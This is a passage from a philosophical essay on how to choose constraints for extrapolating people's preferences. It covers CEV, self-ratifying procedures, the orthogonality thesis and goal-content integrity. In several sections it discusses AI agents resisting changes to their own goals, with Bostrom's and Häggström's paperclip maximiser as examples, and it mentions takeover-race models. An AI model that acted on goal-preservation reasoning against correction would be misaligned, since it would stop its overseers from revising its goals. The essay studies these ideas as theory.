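Even if someone has a clear view about procedures, it's not obvious why that view should outrank her other attitudes. Sobel notes that the philosopher Michael Smith makes a related objection to Humean theories of practical reason, which base reasons on desires. Smith argues that these theories provide no reason to favour a desire about one's desires over a stronger desire. The same objection applies to giving priority to Fred's wish to be free of hatred.

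Most readers are inclined to side with Fred's wish because they also want him to stop hating Steve. They are less inclined to side with the wish in the opposite kind of case. A boy grows up in a village where everyone thinks that pity for strangers is a weakness. He pities a hungry traveller and wishes he didn't. A procedure that always gave priority to attitudes about attitudes would remove his pity, and few people would think this had helped him.

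A defender could say that whether a desire counts depends on how strongly the person identifies with it. Sobel mentions a view of this kind from Robert Noggle. But the boy may identify with his village's ideals more than with his pity. Enoch also asks Noggle, as he asks Hubin, why only some desires should count.

Consistency raises the same question. Someone may want her views to be consistent and also want to keep several that conflict. If the procedure treats consistency as an absolute requirement, it has to delete some of those views, however much she cares about them. If consistency is only one of the things she wants, she might reasonably accept some inconsistency to keep the others. Her wish to be consistent doesn't determine how much consistency should count.

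The other problem is that an agent can no longer choose the wrong procedure. Suppose a young man wants a procedure that fixes his values at whatever he believes at eighteen and ignores everything he learns afterwards. Many people would call this a mistake and say he'd regret it if he knew more. But if his present attitudes determine which procedure is right for him, what he would think if he knew more doesn't count against his choice. People also revise their own procedures. Someone who learns that her favourite way of reflecting would make her stop caring about her children may decide that something is wrong with it.

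Rosati proposes a middle way called "two-tier internalism". As Sobel summarises it, it relies on the desires people would have under conditions that they themselves find authoritative, at least when they are sober and aware. The procedure would then ignore instructions that someone gives while drunk, which is an improvement. But the young man may be sober, and the boy may be well aware of what he's wishing for. A designer could exclude their choices by replacing "sober and aware" with "fully informed and wise", but then the authority would come from what they would want after idealisation instead of what they want now.

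### What the agent would want after idealisation

The obvious criticism of the young man is that he wouldn't choose his procedure if he were wiser. But somebody has to define "wiser" first, and others could question that definition, so a designer could look for a procedure that supports itself.

Let f(p) be the procedure that an agent endorses after undergoing procedure p. A self-ratifying procedure is a fixed point of f, meaning that f(p) = p. There may be no such procedure, or there may be several.

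For example, let Ines be the altruist who knows that the egoist novel would convert her. She is considering four procedures:

- p₁ has her study history and philosophy without the novel. She stays an altruist and is glad she avoided propaganda, so f(p₁) = p₁.
- p₂ has her study the same material and read the novel. She becomes an egoist and considers the novel a revelation, so f(p₂) = p₂.
- p₃ has her reflect alone. She comes to suspect that nobody has properly challenged her views, and wishes she had argued with others, so f(p₃) = p₄.
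- p₄ has her argue with others. She comes to suspect that she gave in to the best talkers, and wishes she had reflected alone, so f(p₄) = p₃.

Under self-ratification, if she starts with p₁ or p₂, she is satisfied at once, but with opposite values. If she starts with p₃ or p₄, she alternates between them and never settles.

Real cases probably have too many self-ratifying procedures more often than too few. If Ines picked one of the four at random after each procedure, the chance that exactly one was self-ratifying would be 4 × ¼ × (¾)³, or about 42%. But people's judgments of what formed their values aren't random. Once Ines is an egoist, she has reason to think well of whatever made her one. Suppose each procedure independently has an 80% chance of being self-ratifying. Then the chance that exactly one is self-ratifying is 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³, or about 2.6%, and the chance that at least two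 are is about 97%. The 80% figure is only an illustration, but any strong tendency to approve of whatever formed one's values has a similar effect.

Skilful brainwashing can pass the test of self-ratification, because a brainwasher who can make Ines want paperclips can probably also make her grateful for the treatment. The test is still somewhat useful, since it excludes procedures that people regret afterwards, including clumsy brainwashing.

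The designer could instead choose the procedure that wins the most endorsements. In Ines's case, the four procedures tie with one endorsement each. The designer could make p₂ win by adding a fifth procedure in which Ines reads the novel in hardback and afterwards endorses p₂, but a similar addition could make p₁ win. The result therefore depends on which procedures the designer lists and on when two of them count as the same.

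More checking doesn't solve the problem either. Ines could have ten copies of herself examine every step of her reasoning for a thousand years, and someone might ask why she doesn't use a hundred copies, or have another panel check the first. The exact number wouldn't matter if larger panels eventually stopped changing the result. But copies who had read the novel might approve different steps from copies who hadn't, even if both groups caught every error of fact and logic. Ines would still have to choose between them.

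### "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated"

CEV contains its own self-ratification condition. The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" makes which of people's desires and traits count depend on their wishes, and Yudkowsky says the procedure should be "consistent under reflection". The clause has two readings, depending on which version of the person does the wishing.

If the present Fred does the wishing, his current opinion about which desires to include is final, and he can't be wrong about it. If an extrapolated Fred does it, the programmers must already have decided which desires to include in order to extrapolate him. Let r be a rule for which of Fred's desires count, and let f(r) be the rule he would endorse after extrapolation under r. On this second reading, the clause requires that f(r) = r.

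The clause works well in Yudkowsky's example. Suppose there are only two rules, one that keeps Fred's hatred of Steve and one that drops it. Yudkowsky stipulates that Fred's hope of no longer hating anyone would grow stronger over the years. Fred would therefore probably endorse dropping the hatred under either rule, so only the rule that drops it is self-ratifying, and Fred would correct the programmers if they started with the other rule.

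This depends on what Fred is like. Suppose he is instead proud of his hatred, because he thinks of it as loyalty to the people Steve has hurt. If the procedure keeps the hatred, he still approves of it. If the procedure weakens the hatred, he is horrified at what he nearly did and wants it left out. Both rules are now self-ratifying, so whether killing Steve counts as something Fred wants depends on which rule the programmers use first.

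The clause is circular if it is meant to define the right procedure from nothing. CEV avoids this because the programmers supply the first procedure, and a computer could then calculate each step from the one before. But for the proud version of Fred, the result still depends on the programmers' choice.

Yudkowsky has a response to cases like p₃ and p₄. He uses the word "muddle" for wishes that contradict themselves, such as those of someone who won't want a banana if he gets one and will complain if he doesn't. Ines is muddled about procedures in much the same way, because she wants to argue with others whenever she has reflected alone, and to reflect alone whenever she has argued with others. The rule that stops the AI when extrapolation becomes too chaotic could therefore cover p₃ and p₄, but it wouldn't help with p₁ and p₂. Ines is content after either of those, so the AI would find no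 muddle and carry on.

For cases with several self-consistent endpoints, Yudkowsky suggests that CEV might extrapolate what "humane philosophers" might think of the possible starting procedures and endpoints, to see whether one obviously stands out as best. By "humane" he means what human beings wish they were, so the programmers would need a procedure for extrapolating the philosophers too. If every reasonable procedure led the philosophers to the same verdict, it wouldn't matter which one the programmers used. But if the egoist novel affected philosophers as it affects Ines, those who had read it would probably recommend p₂ and the rest p₁.

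## Why minds with different goals prefer different constraints

Ines has no neutral way to choose between p₁ and p₂, but she can still choose. She knows that p₁ would leave her an altruist and p₂ would make her an egoist. She is an altruist now and cares about the people she would stop helping under p₂, so she prefers p₁. An egoist who knew this too would prefer p₂, and neither would be wrong about what the procedures do.

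Her reasoning generalises:

1. Someone will act on the preferences that an extrapolation procedure returns, so the choice of procedure affects what the world will be like.
2. An agent choosing between procedures compares the worlds they would bring about.
3. It compares those worlds by the final goals it has when it chooses.
4. So it prefers constraints whose results serve those goals. If the procedure will run on the agent itself, these are usually constraints that protect its goals from change.
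5. Agents with different final goals rank the worlds differently.
6. So they can rank the constraints differently, even if they agree about what each constraint would do.

Let W(C) be the world that results when someone acts on the preferences extrapolated under constraints C, and let uₐ measure how good a world is by agent a's present goals. Then a prefers C to C′ when uₐ(W(C)) > uₐ(W(C′)). How pleased a would be afterwards matters only if a's present goals include being pleased. This is why the egoist Ines's gratitude for the novel doesn't persuade the altruist Ines.

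Step 6 is only the claim that the rankings can differ. Minds with different goals can still agree on some comparisons. For example, a gardener who cares only about roses and one who cares only about beans would both reject a procedure that returned random preferences. It is easy to prove that no constraint suits every possible mind, because for any constraint, one can imagine a mind whose only goal is that nobody ever uses it. Such a mind may be possible, but a designer learns very little from that. The argument matters more if minds with less contrived goals also disagree.

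### Three minds and three procedures

Suppose a hedonist, a traditionalist and a paperclip maximiser share a world and must pick one procedure for everyone in it. A powerful AI will then act on the results. Procedure A gives everyone vivid acquaintance with every experience. Procedure B keeps the founding commitments of the traditionalist's community fixed and extrapolates everyone within them. Procedure C adds only facts. Each of the three scores the resulting worlds from 0 to 10 by its own goals:

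| | A: every experience | B: founding commitments fixed | C: only facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Traditionalist | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Paperclip maximiser | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The scores are invented and show only the structure of the disagreement, but there are plausible reasons for them. The hedonist expects people who have felt every pleasure to want more pleasure, while the traditionalist expects the same experiences to make people lose interest in their vows. The paperclip maximiser does badly under A because everyone, including itself, may come to care about something else. Under B, it gets only the paperclips the community needs for its records. Under C, it keeps its goal and learns a lot about metallurgy, which helps it make paperclips.

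Each of them has a different favourite. None of them ranks C last, so they might settle on it if they had to bargain, but the hedonist could vote for C and still think A was better. But the widower who wants nobody ever to use the facts about his late wife would rank C last.

Some of this disagreement might disappear if the three could predict better. If the hedonist learned that A would drive most people mad, she might cut its score to 3 and put C first. But the traditionalist gives A a low score because he thinks it would dissolve the commitments he cares about. If he is right, a more accurate forecast would give him no reason to raise the score.

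### Why an agent protects its goals

Step 4 relies on what Bostrom (2012) calls "goal-content integrity" in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent is more likely to promote its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. It doesn't have the same reason to protect its subgoals, which it will routinely want to revise as it learns more.

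Olle Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) illustrates the idea with a paperclip maximiser that considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. The maximiser judges each option by how many paperclips would result. Suppose it expects to make a billion if it keeps its goal and a few thousand if it switches. It would then keep its goal, even if it foresaw that after switching it would love wetlands and be horrified by its former life.

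Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, as long as another copy with the same goals keeps running. If its goals changed, its survival might do nothing to advance its original goals.

An agent can still have reason to change its goals. In another of Häggström's cases, the paperclip maximiser is ordered to switch to preserving ecosystems, works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips, and rewrites its goal. Obeying could have that result if, for instance, someone stronger would otherwise melt down every existing paperclip. Bostrom lists similar situations. An agent may adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or change its goals because others care what they are. It may also delete part of a complicated goal that takes more resources to store than it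 is ever likely to be worth. These cases fit step 3 even though the original goal doesn't survive, because the agent can give it up to serve what it wants now.

Southan, Ward and Semler make a more basic objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). An agent fails in means-rationality if it has a goal and doesn't take a means that the goal requires. But an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it isn't a failure of this kind. They conclude that means-rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

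This seems right about an agent that wakes up one day and no longer cares about paperclips, but it is less convincing about an agent that chooses a procedure in advance. If a paperclip maximiser signs up on Monday for a treatment that will replace its goal on Friday, it still wants paperclips on Monday and is doing something it expects to prevent them. It could escape this criticism by dropping the goal when it signed up, but then it wouldn't be choosing by that goal. Step 4 is therefore better understood as a prediction about agents that still care about their goals when they choose. It doesn't show that an agent would be irrational to stop caring.

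Ines might say she should also avoid the novel because egoism is wrong. In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a co-author grants that an agent who believes an outcome is wrong might have a reason not to become someone who would bring it about. But the co-author adds that defenders of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same means, can't rely on this reason because their thesis doesn't assume moral realism. An anti-realist who uses the six steps can't rely on it either. Ines can still avoid the novel because she cares about the people she helps.

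### Choosing for oneself and choosing for everybody

An agent that wants its own goals protected needn't want anyone else's protected. The paperclip maximiser would choose a procedure for itself that kept its goal fixed, but would prefer one for its neighbours that turned them into paperclip maximisers too. Similarly, a missionary may hope that other people will keep an open mind while he guards his own faith. So goal-content integrity doesn't lead agents to a general rule that procedures should preserve goals.

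The distinction also changes the maximiser's view of B. In the table, B keeps the traditionalist's founding commitments fixed for everybody, and the maximiser hates it. The maximiser would probably like B about as much as C if B kept each agent's own founding commitments fixed and the maximiser were choosing only for itself.

When the procedure covers everybody, protecting one's own goals matters much less than choosing the shared constraints. Suppose an AI gives equal weight to eight billion people. If Ines alone reads the novel and becomes an egoist, one eight-billionth of the total weight shifts to egoism. If the constraints have everyone read it and a quarter of them become egoists, a quarter of the weight shifts. Ines might therefore accept risks to her own values but insist on strict constraints for the shared procedure. Someone else might do the opposite, because she dreads becoming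 a person she wouldn't recognize but is curious about what everyone else would come to value.

Many people also want each person to live by that person's own values, which narrows the disagreement. For example, Farida manages some money for her brother, who has joined a silent monastic order and can't answer letters. She wants to spend it as he would want if he knew what she knows. Because she respects him, she rejects any procedure for extrapolating his preferences that would make him agree with her. But what he would want might depend on whether the procedure held his vow fixed or let him experience the life he gave up, so she still has to choose the constraints.

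### Agents whose goals are unsettled

The argument assumes that the agent already has goals to judge the results by. Someone who doesn't yet know what she values may have little to protect and may welcome a procedure that could change her mind.

Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes a spectrum of approaches to reflection for people who lack confidence in moral realism. Someone who reflects conservatively guards some of her opinions, which Gloor calls convictions, against drift. Someone who reflects open-mindedly tries to learn as much as possible before forming any convictions. Gloor thinks neither approach is best for everybody and very few people should adopt either extreme.

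Gloor compares moral views to mountains. If fog hides most of the landscape, a person who wants to act morally has good reason to keep exploring. If the fog lifts and reveals several mountains, she may feel that the choice between them is arbitrary. She then loses nothing by exploring further, in case she has misread the landscape. But another person who sees the same mountains may already want to climb one of them. She would be giving it up if she returned to open-minded reflection, and if she is right about the landscape, he says, "that's an actual loss".

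Here is an example with invented numbers. Let q be the probability that there is a moral truth that open-minded reflection would find. Acting on that truth is worth 10. If it exists, a view that someone adopts without further reflection has an even chance of being right, and is worth 5 on average. If there is no such truth, open-minded reflection ends somewhere fairly arbitrary, which is worth 4.

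- A person with a firm conviction values acting on it at 10 if there is no truth to find. Keeping it is worth 10(1 − q) + 5q, or 10 − 5q. Deferring to reflection is worth 4(1 − q) + 10q, or 4 + 6q. She should defer only if q is above 6/11, or about 55%.
- For an unsettled person, picking a view now is as arbitrary as what reflection would return, so it is worth 4 if there is no truth to find. Picking now is worth 4 + q overall and deferring is worth 4 + 6q. She should defer if q is above zero.

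The two people agree about how likely it is that a moral truth exists and about what reflection would do, but they differ in what they would give up.

The calculation depends on Gloor's view that a conviction can matter just as much to the person who holds it whether or not moral realism is true. Someone who thinks that nothing matters without moral truth would set all the values to 0 for the case where realism is false. Keeping a conviction would then be worth 5q and deferring 10q, so even a person with firm views should bet on realism and defer. Gloor lists this belief, when unexamined, among the bad reasons for deferring. He thinks a better reason is that someone still feels unsure after trying to form an opinion, or suspects that her picture of the options is badly incomplete.

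In the comments on Gloor's essay, Wei Dai objects that he is too confused about matters such as consciousness to form moral convictions safely. He also expects that enhanced intelligence would let him think of many new arguments. He sees no way to stop a persuasive one from changing his mind except to hard-code a belief, which he thinks could damage the rest of his thinking. Gloor replies that a conviction needn't be so rigid. It can be little more than great confidence that one won't change one's mind, along with extra concern about changing it for reasons one wouldn't endorse. Gloor wouldn't mind much if peer pressure led him to like beetroot, but he would mind if it changed his moral views.

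Gloor agrees that questions about consciousness can wait. Whether to devote one's life to other people seems different to him, because the question is urgent and he doubts that answering it depends on future technology. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about rigidity, but Wei Dai still has to decide which ways of changing his mind he endorses, and that is a choice of constraints.

Even someone who wants to stay open-minded has to make some choices before she starts reflecting on her values. Gloor imagines doing this in a comfortable retreat, with an AI adviser and the outside world paused. Nobody there is in urgent need. A woman who would have devoted her life to fighting poverty after meeting hungry people might never form that commitment in such a place. She could recreate the urgency in a simulation, but then she would be deciding how much urgency should influence her.

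Some people's values may be unsettled without their knowing it. A contribution to the online discussion *Reminder: Morality is unsolved* describes people who know they are uncertain and are willing to reflect carefully. An AI could help them without first solving ethics, by keeping them safe, gathering resources for them and letting them work out their own values. The writer then asks about everyone else, including people whose apparent values can change in arbitrary and extreme ways as they interact with others. Such a person might be certain on Monday that B is best and equally certain of A by Thursday. Under Step 3, he would choose by the goals he has that day, so a designer would still have to decide which day to ask him.

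### Agents who want the good or want correction

Suppose Amara wants to do whatever is best. She currently thinks helping people is best, but she would give this up if she learned that it wasn't. A procedure that ended her altruism by finding the truth wouldn't threaten her final goal. Amara still fits the six steps, because she wouldn't want a procedure to make her stop caring about what is best. But other people can share this goal even if they now hold very different moral views. If the hedonist and the traditionalist both had it, they would want the procedure most likely to find the truth. Any disagreement about whether A or B was more reliable would be about a matter of fact.

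This is probably the moral realist's best reply to the argument. It is much weaker if there is no independent truth about what is best. Amara might then mean by "best" whatever she would consider best after idealisation, and she would still have to say which idealisation. Or she might find that she has no goal left to guide her actions.

It's also unclear how many people have Amara's goal in its pure form. Gloor describes people who want to act morally because of concrete things, such as saving a drowning child, and who wouldn't say they do it "because it's moral". We could test Amara by asking what she would do if an inquiry she trusted concluded that paperclips were the only good. If she would start making them, she wants the good whatever it is. Most people would suspect the inquiry instead, which suggests that they have some goals they wouldn't let it decide.

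Other agents want some of their goals to change. Bostrom mentions an agent whose final goals include becoming the sort of agent that is motivated by values such as compassion. Samir, a human example, grew up among people who despised a neighbouring minority, and suspects he absorbed more of their contempt than he can see. He wants a procedure to remove it, though he can't list in advance which of his attitudes will go. A constraint that protected all his present attitudes would defeat one of his most important goals.

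But Samir wouldn't accept just any change as a correction. A procedure that made him despise everybody equally would remove his prejudice, but it would appall him. He wants to become fairer by becoming kinder. The boy whose village considers pity a weakness also wants to be corrected, so that he feels less pity. Both could agree that people should be open to having their goals corrected and still prefer opposite constraints.

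### Human goals

The argument best fits an agent like the paperclip maximiser, which, unlike people, can look up what it wants and compare what each procedure would lead to. Bostrom observes that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests that this may often be because they don't know precisely what those goals are.

For a person, step 3 can therefore become circular. Denny might want to choose the procedure that best serves what he really cares about. He should perhaps avoid a procedure that makes him picture dying children for hours if what he really cares about is music, but welcome it if it is other people's lives. He can't tell which until he has decided how to interpret his mixed reactions, and he was hoping the procedure would do that for him.

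This makes the argument less precise about people, but it doesn't give them all reason to accept the same constraint. Denny and his neighbour may both lack a definite ranking of A, B and C and still not agree about anything. Most people also have some goals firm enough to choose by. Denny may not know how much he cares about music, but he knows he doesn't want to become cruel, so he can reject any procedure he expects to make him cruel.

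### Whether liking the results is the right kind of reason

Even if the six steps correctly describe what agents prefer, someone might doubt that those preferences have any bearing on which constraint is correct. For example, two cousins might disagree about whether their late aunt signed a will that leaves one of them her house. Each wants the house, so she prefers the handwriting expert who is more likely to decide in her favour, but wanting the house is the wrong kind of reason to believe that expert's verdict. One expert may be more reliable than the other, even though the cousins' preferences may keep conflicting however clever they are.

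A moral realist can say the same about the table. The paperclip maximiser prefers C because C leads to paperclips, which is no evidence that C finds moral truth. On this view, the argument shows that different minds would want different constraints, which is a practical problem for anyone who has to deal with those minds. It doesn't show that no constraint is correct.

An idealising subjectivist can't reply in this way. For her, choosing a constraint is less like choosing an expert and more like two neighbours choosing a rule for sharing a garden. Once they know what each rule would do to the garden and whether they would like the result, there is no further fact about which rule is correct. If choosing constraints is like this, a constraint's results are a good reason to choose or reject it, and the disagreement in the table is only about which constraints to use.

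This second answer seems right if subjectivism is true, but it creates a difficulty for subjectivists. If Ines accepts only procedures that keep her an altruist, she can't use them to decide whether to be one. She can use them only to become a better altruist, and for that she needs little more than accurate facts about how to help people. But if she judges procedures only by how fair they look, she may have to accept becoming an egoist. She could compromise by rejecting any procedure that would make her indifferent to other people, but letting the procedures she accepts change her mind about whom to help and how much to keep for herself. This limit is itself a constraint, and an egoist or a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to set it in the same place.

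## What the comparison with the orthogonality thesis shows

The egoist and the paperclip maximiser might set that limit elsewhere only because they haven't thought hard enough. Many people expect very intelligent minds to end up with sensible goals, and such minds might also end up with the same constraints. The orthogonality thesis is the best-known reason to doubt that expectation about goals, and the question is whether the same reasoning works for constraints.

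### The thesis and the main arguments for it

In the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could be extraordinarily good at these and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom compares the thesis to Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. If Hume was right, the AI could learn every fact without acquiring a new goal.

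Bostrom's thesis can hold even if Hume is wrong, though. Suppose that anyone who fully understood why cruelty is wrong would have some motivation to avoid it. The sand-counter might have that motivation but a stronger desire to count sand. It might also be superb at planning but never come to believe that cruelty is wrong, if understanding cruelty takes some further ability.

Armstrong thinks the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, so he defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). An agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't get much done. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are cripplingly complex, and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

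His main argument is that denying this commits people to very strong claims. If no highly intelligent agent could have a certain goal G, then a society that spent a million years and vast resources trying to build one with that goal would have to fail, and no training or evolution could produce one either. It would also be impossible to build an "oracle", an AI that accurately answers questions about the world, because anyone who had one could connect it to an ordinary AI that wanted G. The ordinary AI would ask the oracle what each available action would lead to and pick the one that best served G, so the two together would be a superintelligent agent with goal G.

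This seems convincing for goals like making paperclips. The oracle argument works less well for minds like ours, in which beliefs and goals are hard to separate, but Armstrong needs only one suitable mind for each goal.

### Three claims that share a name

People use "orthogonality" for at least three claims of different strength:

- Possibility: for almost any final goal, a highly intelligent mind with that goal could exist.
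- Ease: such a mind needn't be any harder to build, or any less efficient, than the goal itself requires.
- Independence: among the minds that actually arise, intelligence and goals are uncorrelated.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls the possibility claim the weak form and the ease claim the strong form. It supports the ease claim with a thought experiment in which aliens pay us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We could work out how to make a great many without special trouble. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions, so it shouldn't need extra cleverness or a peculiar blind spot. If the aliens instead paid us to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, we would fail because the task is impossible, and so would a mind that wanted this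 for its own sake.

In the comments on that entry, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that anyone should be very confident of the ease claim. He thinks agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, but that this is little evidence about efficiency. A powerful agent might contain many internal processes, some of which tend to spread whether or not they serve its overall goal. Keeping them in check takes effort, and an agent that simply wanted to spread could avoid some of it.

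A small advantage may not matter much in a single contest. In Christiano's toy model, two projects race to take over the world, and luck typically makes a project's productivity vary by a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap wins about 48% of the time. But he adds that the handicap matters more if the luck averages out. If each project's result depends on 100 independent rounds, the handicapped project wins about 30% of the time, and with 1,000 rounds, about 5%. So the independence claim could be badly false even if the ease claim is very nearly true.

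Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong establishes independence. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. He expects some correlation, since he thinks an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human values. Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's goals sounds like independence, but his arguments are about which agents could exist or which we could build, and he expects real designers to aim at a narrow range of goals.

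### The same claim about constraints

The corresponding claim about extrapolation is that for almost any level of intelligence and any set of constraints, there could be a mind that prefers those constraints. This follows from the possibility claim. Let C be any set of constraints, and let m be a mind whose final goal is that everyone uses C whenever they extrapolate anybody's preferences. In the earlier notation, uₘ(W) is 1 if everyone in W uses C, and 0 otherwise. If a highly intelligent mind can have almost any final goal, it can have this one, and it will prefer C to every other set. An equally intelligent mind could have the same kind of goal about a different set, C′.

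Armstrong's exceptions also apply to constraints, but this creates a complication because he excludes goals that refer to the agent's intelligence, and constraints often concern how much to enhance it. A mind that wanted designers to reduce its intelligence to an ant's before asking what it wanted might not stay intelligent for long. But it could want them to do this to everybody else, and stay intelligent enough itself to make them do it.

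Mind m is as contrived as the earlier mind whose only goal was that nobody use a given constraint, and a designer learns just as little from it. The same proof would work for a rule requiring extrapolated people to wear a green hat while they reflect.

The possibility claim also leaves a gap in the argument about greater intelligence. That argument concerns what would happen to minds as they became more intelligent, whereas Armstrong says he isn't trying to show that an agent's goals and intelligence can vary freely over time. He claims only that certain agents can exist. A ninety-year-old who has never needed glasses could exist even though ageing affects people's eyesight. Similarly, a superintelligent egoist could exist even if becoming superintelligent would turn the egoist Ines back into an altruist.

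Goal-content integrity can partly fill the gap. Armstrong points out that if every mind drifted towards the same few goals as it improved, this would have to happen even to minds that foresaw it and did all they could to prevent it. That is hard to believe of a paperclip maximiser that can inspect its own program. Ines can't inspect herself in this way. She might expect to stay an egoist and try hard to, but still change her mind after reading something unexpected.

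### From possible disagreement to arbitrariness

Even if for every constraint there could be a brilliant mind that rejects it, it wouldn't follow that the choice of constraints is arbitrary. A mind could know that 2 + 2 = 4 and still have as its only final goal that nobody ever does arithmetic. It might even use arithmetic to pursue that goal. Its opposition to arithmetic would give us no reason to think that arithmetic is arbitrary.

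Arbital considers the objection that the orthogonality thesis proves too much, because if there are so many possible minds that some of them want paperclips, then presumably some of them sincerely believe that 2 + 2 = 5. It grants that an argument from the sheer number of possible minds supports both conclusions equally, but the better arguments for the thesis support only the first. A mind that wants paperclips can do science as well as any other, because it can see that science leads to paperclips, whereas a mind that really believes 2 + 2 = 5 will eventually make practical mistakes, such as building a bridge that falls down.

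Goals and arithmetic do differ in this way, and some constraints resemble arithmetic while others resemble goals. A procedure that gets the facts wrong will give bad advice to almost anyone with a goal. But the proud version of Fred need not have a similar problem if his procedure keeps his hatred of Steve, because he can predict Steve's movements just as well with or without it.

Still, that shows only that keeping the hatred doesn't make Fred worse at getting what he wants. To conclude that no constraint is privileged, we need a further premise, for example that an agent has reason to accept a constraint only if doing so serves the agent's goals. For any constraint, there could be a mind whose goals it doesn't serve, and given that premise, such a mind would have no reason to accept it.

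A moral realist will reject the premise. She can say that the maximiser has a reason to care about people but isn't moved by it, much as someone can have a reason to see a dentist without feeling any motivation to go. Idealising subjectivists accept something close to the premise, but they get it from their view of value, not from the orthogonality thesis, which implies only that such a mind is possible. Arbital likewise stresses that the thesis describes which minds could exist and doesn't imply that human values are arbitrary. On its account, a maximiser that takes people apart for their atoms has worked out which action leads to more paperclips, and may well be right about that, but it isn't disagreeing with them about what human life is worth.

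The disagreement itself can't replace the premise. One could argue that if there were a truth about which constraints are correct, two equally intelligent minds that knew all the other facts would both find it, and since two such minds could disagree forever, there is no such truth. But a realist can deny that they are equally good at finding this particular truth. Two people can be equally good at chess and geometry although only one of them can hear when a piano is out of tune. If we insist that neither mind is missing anything, we have already assumed that there is no truth about which constraints are correct.

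In a separate paper, Enoch distinguishes several arguments that moral disagreement is a problem for realists, and he is sceptical of all of them. Some fail outright or beg the question, as this one seems to. Others pose a challenge that realists may be able to meet, or turn out to rest on something other than disagreement when stated carefully.

Actual disagreement can still be evidence, in a way that merely possible disagreement usually can't. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that there is a truth about constraints. She learns that a brilliant mind could reject her favourite one. If she expected this whether or not there was such a truth, she should stay at 50%. Now suppose she finds that careful, well-informed people go on disagreeing after years of discussion. If she thinks this would happen with 90% probability if there is no truth and 60% if there is, she should lower her estimate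 to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9), or 40%. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

Some moral realists think that moral truths, by their nature, motivate anyone who understands them. If a mind could understand and perfectly predict everything people say about morality and still go on making paperclips, it would be a counterexample to this view, even if no such mind ever exists. These realists could reply that such a mind doesn't truly understand morality, but then they have to explain what it fails to understand, given that it makes no mistakes about anything else.

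### Constraints that concern knowledge

The comparison works least well for constraints that add facts. Like the man who wanted gin, an agent with almost any goal does better with accurate beliefs. Suppose the paperclip maximiser can dig only one of two mines. One holds enough ore for 100 million paperclips and the other is empty, but the maximiser has no idea which is which. If it guesses, it gets 50 million paperclips on average. If it finds out first, it gets 100 million, so the information is worth up to 50 million paperclips. Someone who wanted the same ore to build hospitals would also benefit from finding out first.

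In general, information is worth the difference between how well an agent can expect to do by choosing with it and how well it can expect to do by choosing without it. In the standard model, this difference is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. So a set of constraints that improves factual knowledge will appeal to far more minds than the green hat, even though some possible mind prefers the hat.

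Bostrom notes several exceptions. Facts that would never affect a decision are worth nothing to an agent that doesn't value knowledge for its own sake, and learning them may take time or storage it would rather use for something else. An agent with a reliable adviser may not need to know much itself. Some agents want to be ignorant of certain things, like a widower who wants to go on believing that his wife was faithful. Others do better if people can see that they don't know something. For example, robbers are less likely to threaten a bank clerk if they can see that she doesn't know the combination of the safe.

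A more serious limit is that all this gives an agent reason to want facts only for itself. The maximiser has no general reason to want a procedure that informs its rivals, who might use what they learn to protect the ore. It also has reason to want facts only if they don't change its goals. Similarly, the traditionalist can accept a procedure that teaches people how to repair the temple roof but reject one that acquaints them with every pleasure, although both add knowledge.

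Consistency gets weaker support than knowledge. Philosophers often defend it on the grounds that others can exploit an inconsistent agent, as with Francene and her tickets. Bostrom considers a similar argument about agents whose beliefs break the rules of probability, since a clever bookmaker can offer them a series of bets that they will accept and are certain to lose money on overall. He replies that an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that never bets, may lose little by leaving some of its beliefs inconsistent, and saves the effort of fixing them. Similarly, if nobody is selling Francene tickets, she may have no pressing reason to let a procedure delete one of her preferences.

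### Whether intelligence includes judging ends

So far "intelligence" has meant skill at learning facts and finding means to a goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, call this instrumental intelligence and distinguish it from general intelligence, which includes everything people can do with their minds. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them. For example, someone brought up to count sand could come to think it is a waste of her life. Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence. But they think a superintelligence should also be able to reflect on its goals if it exceeds people at practically everything. In their view, defenders of orthogonality would need substantial new arguments to show that such a mind could keep any goal whatever.

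"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" claims that the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity uses "intelligence" in the general sense in one premise and the instrumental sense in another. The distinction matters just as much for constraints on extrapolated preferences. If greater intelligence includes being better at judging ends, more intelligent minds might also be better at judging constraints, and the orthogonality thesis would give us no reason to expect them to keep disagreeing.

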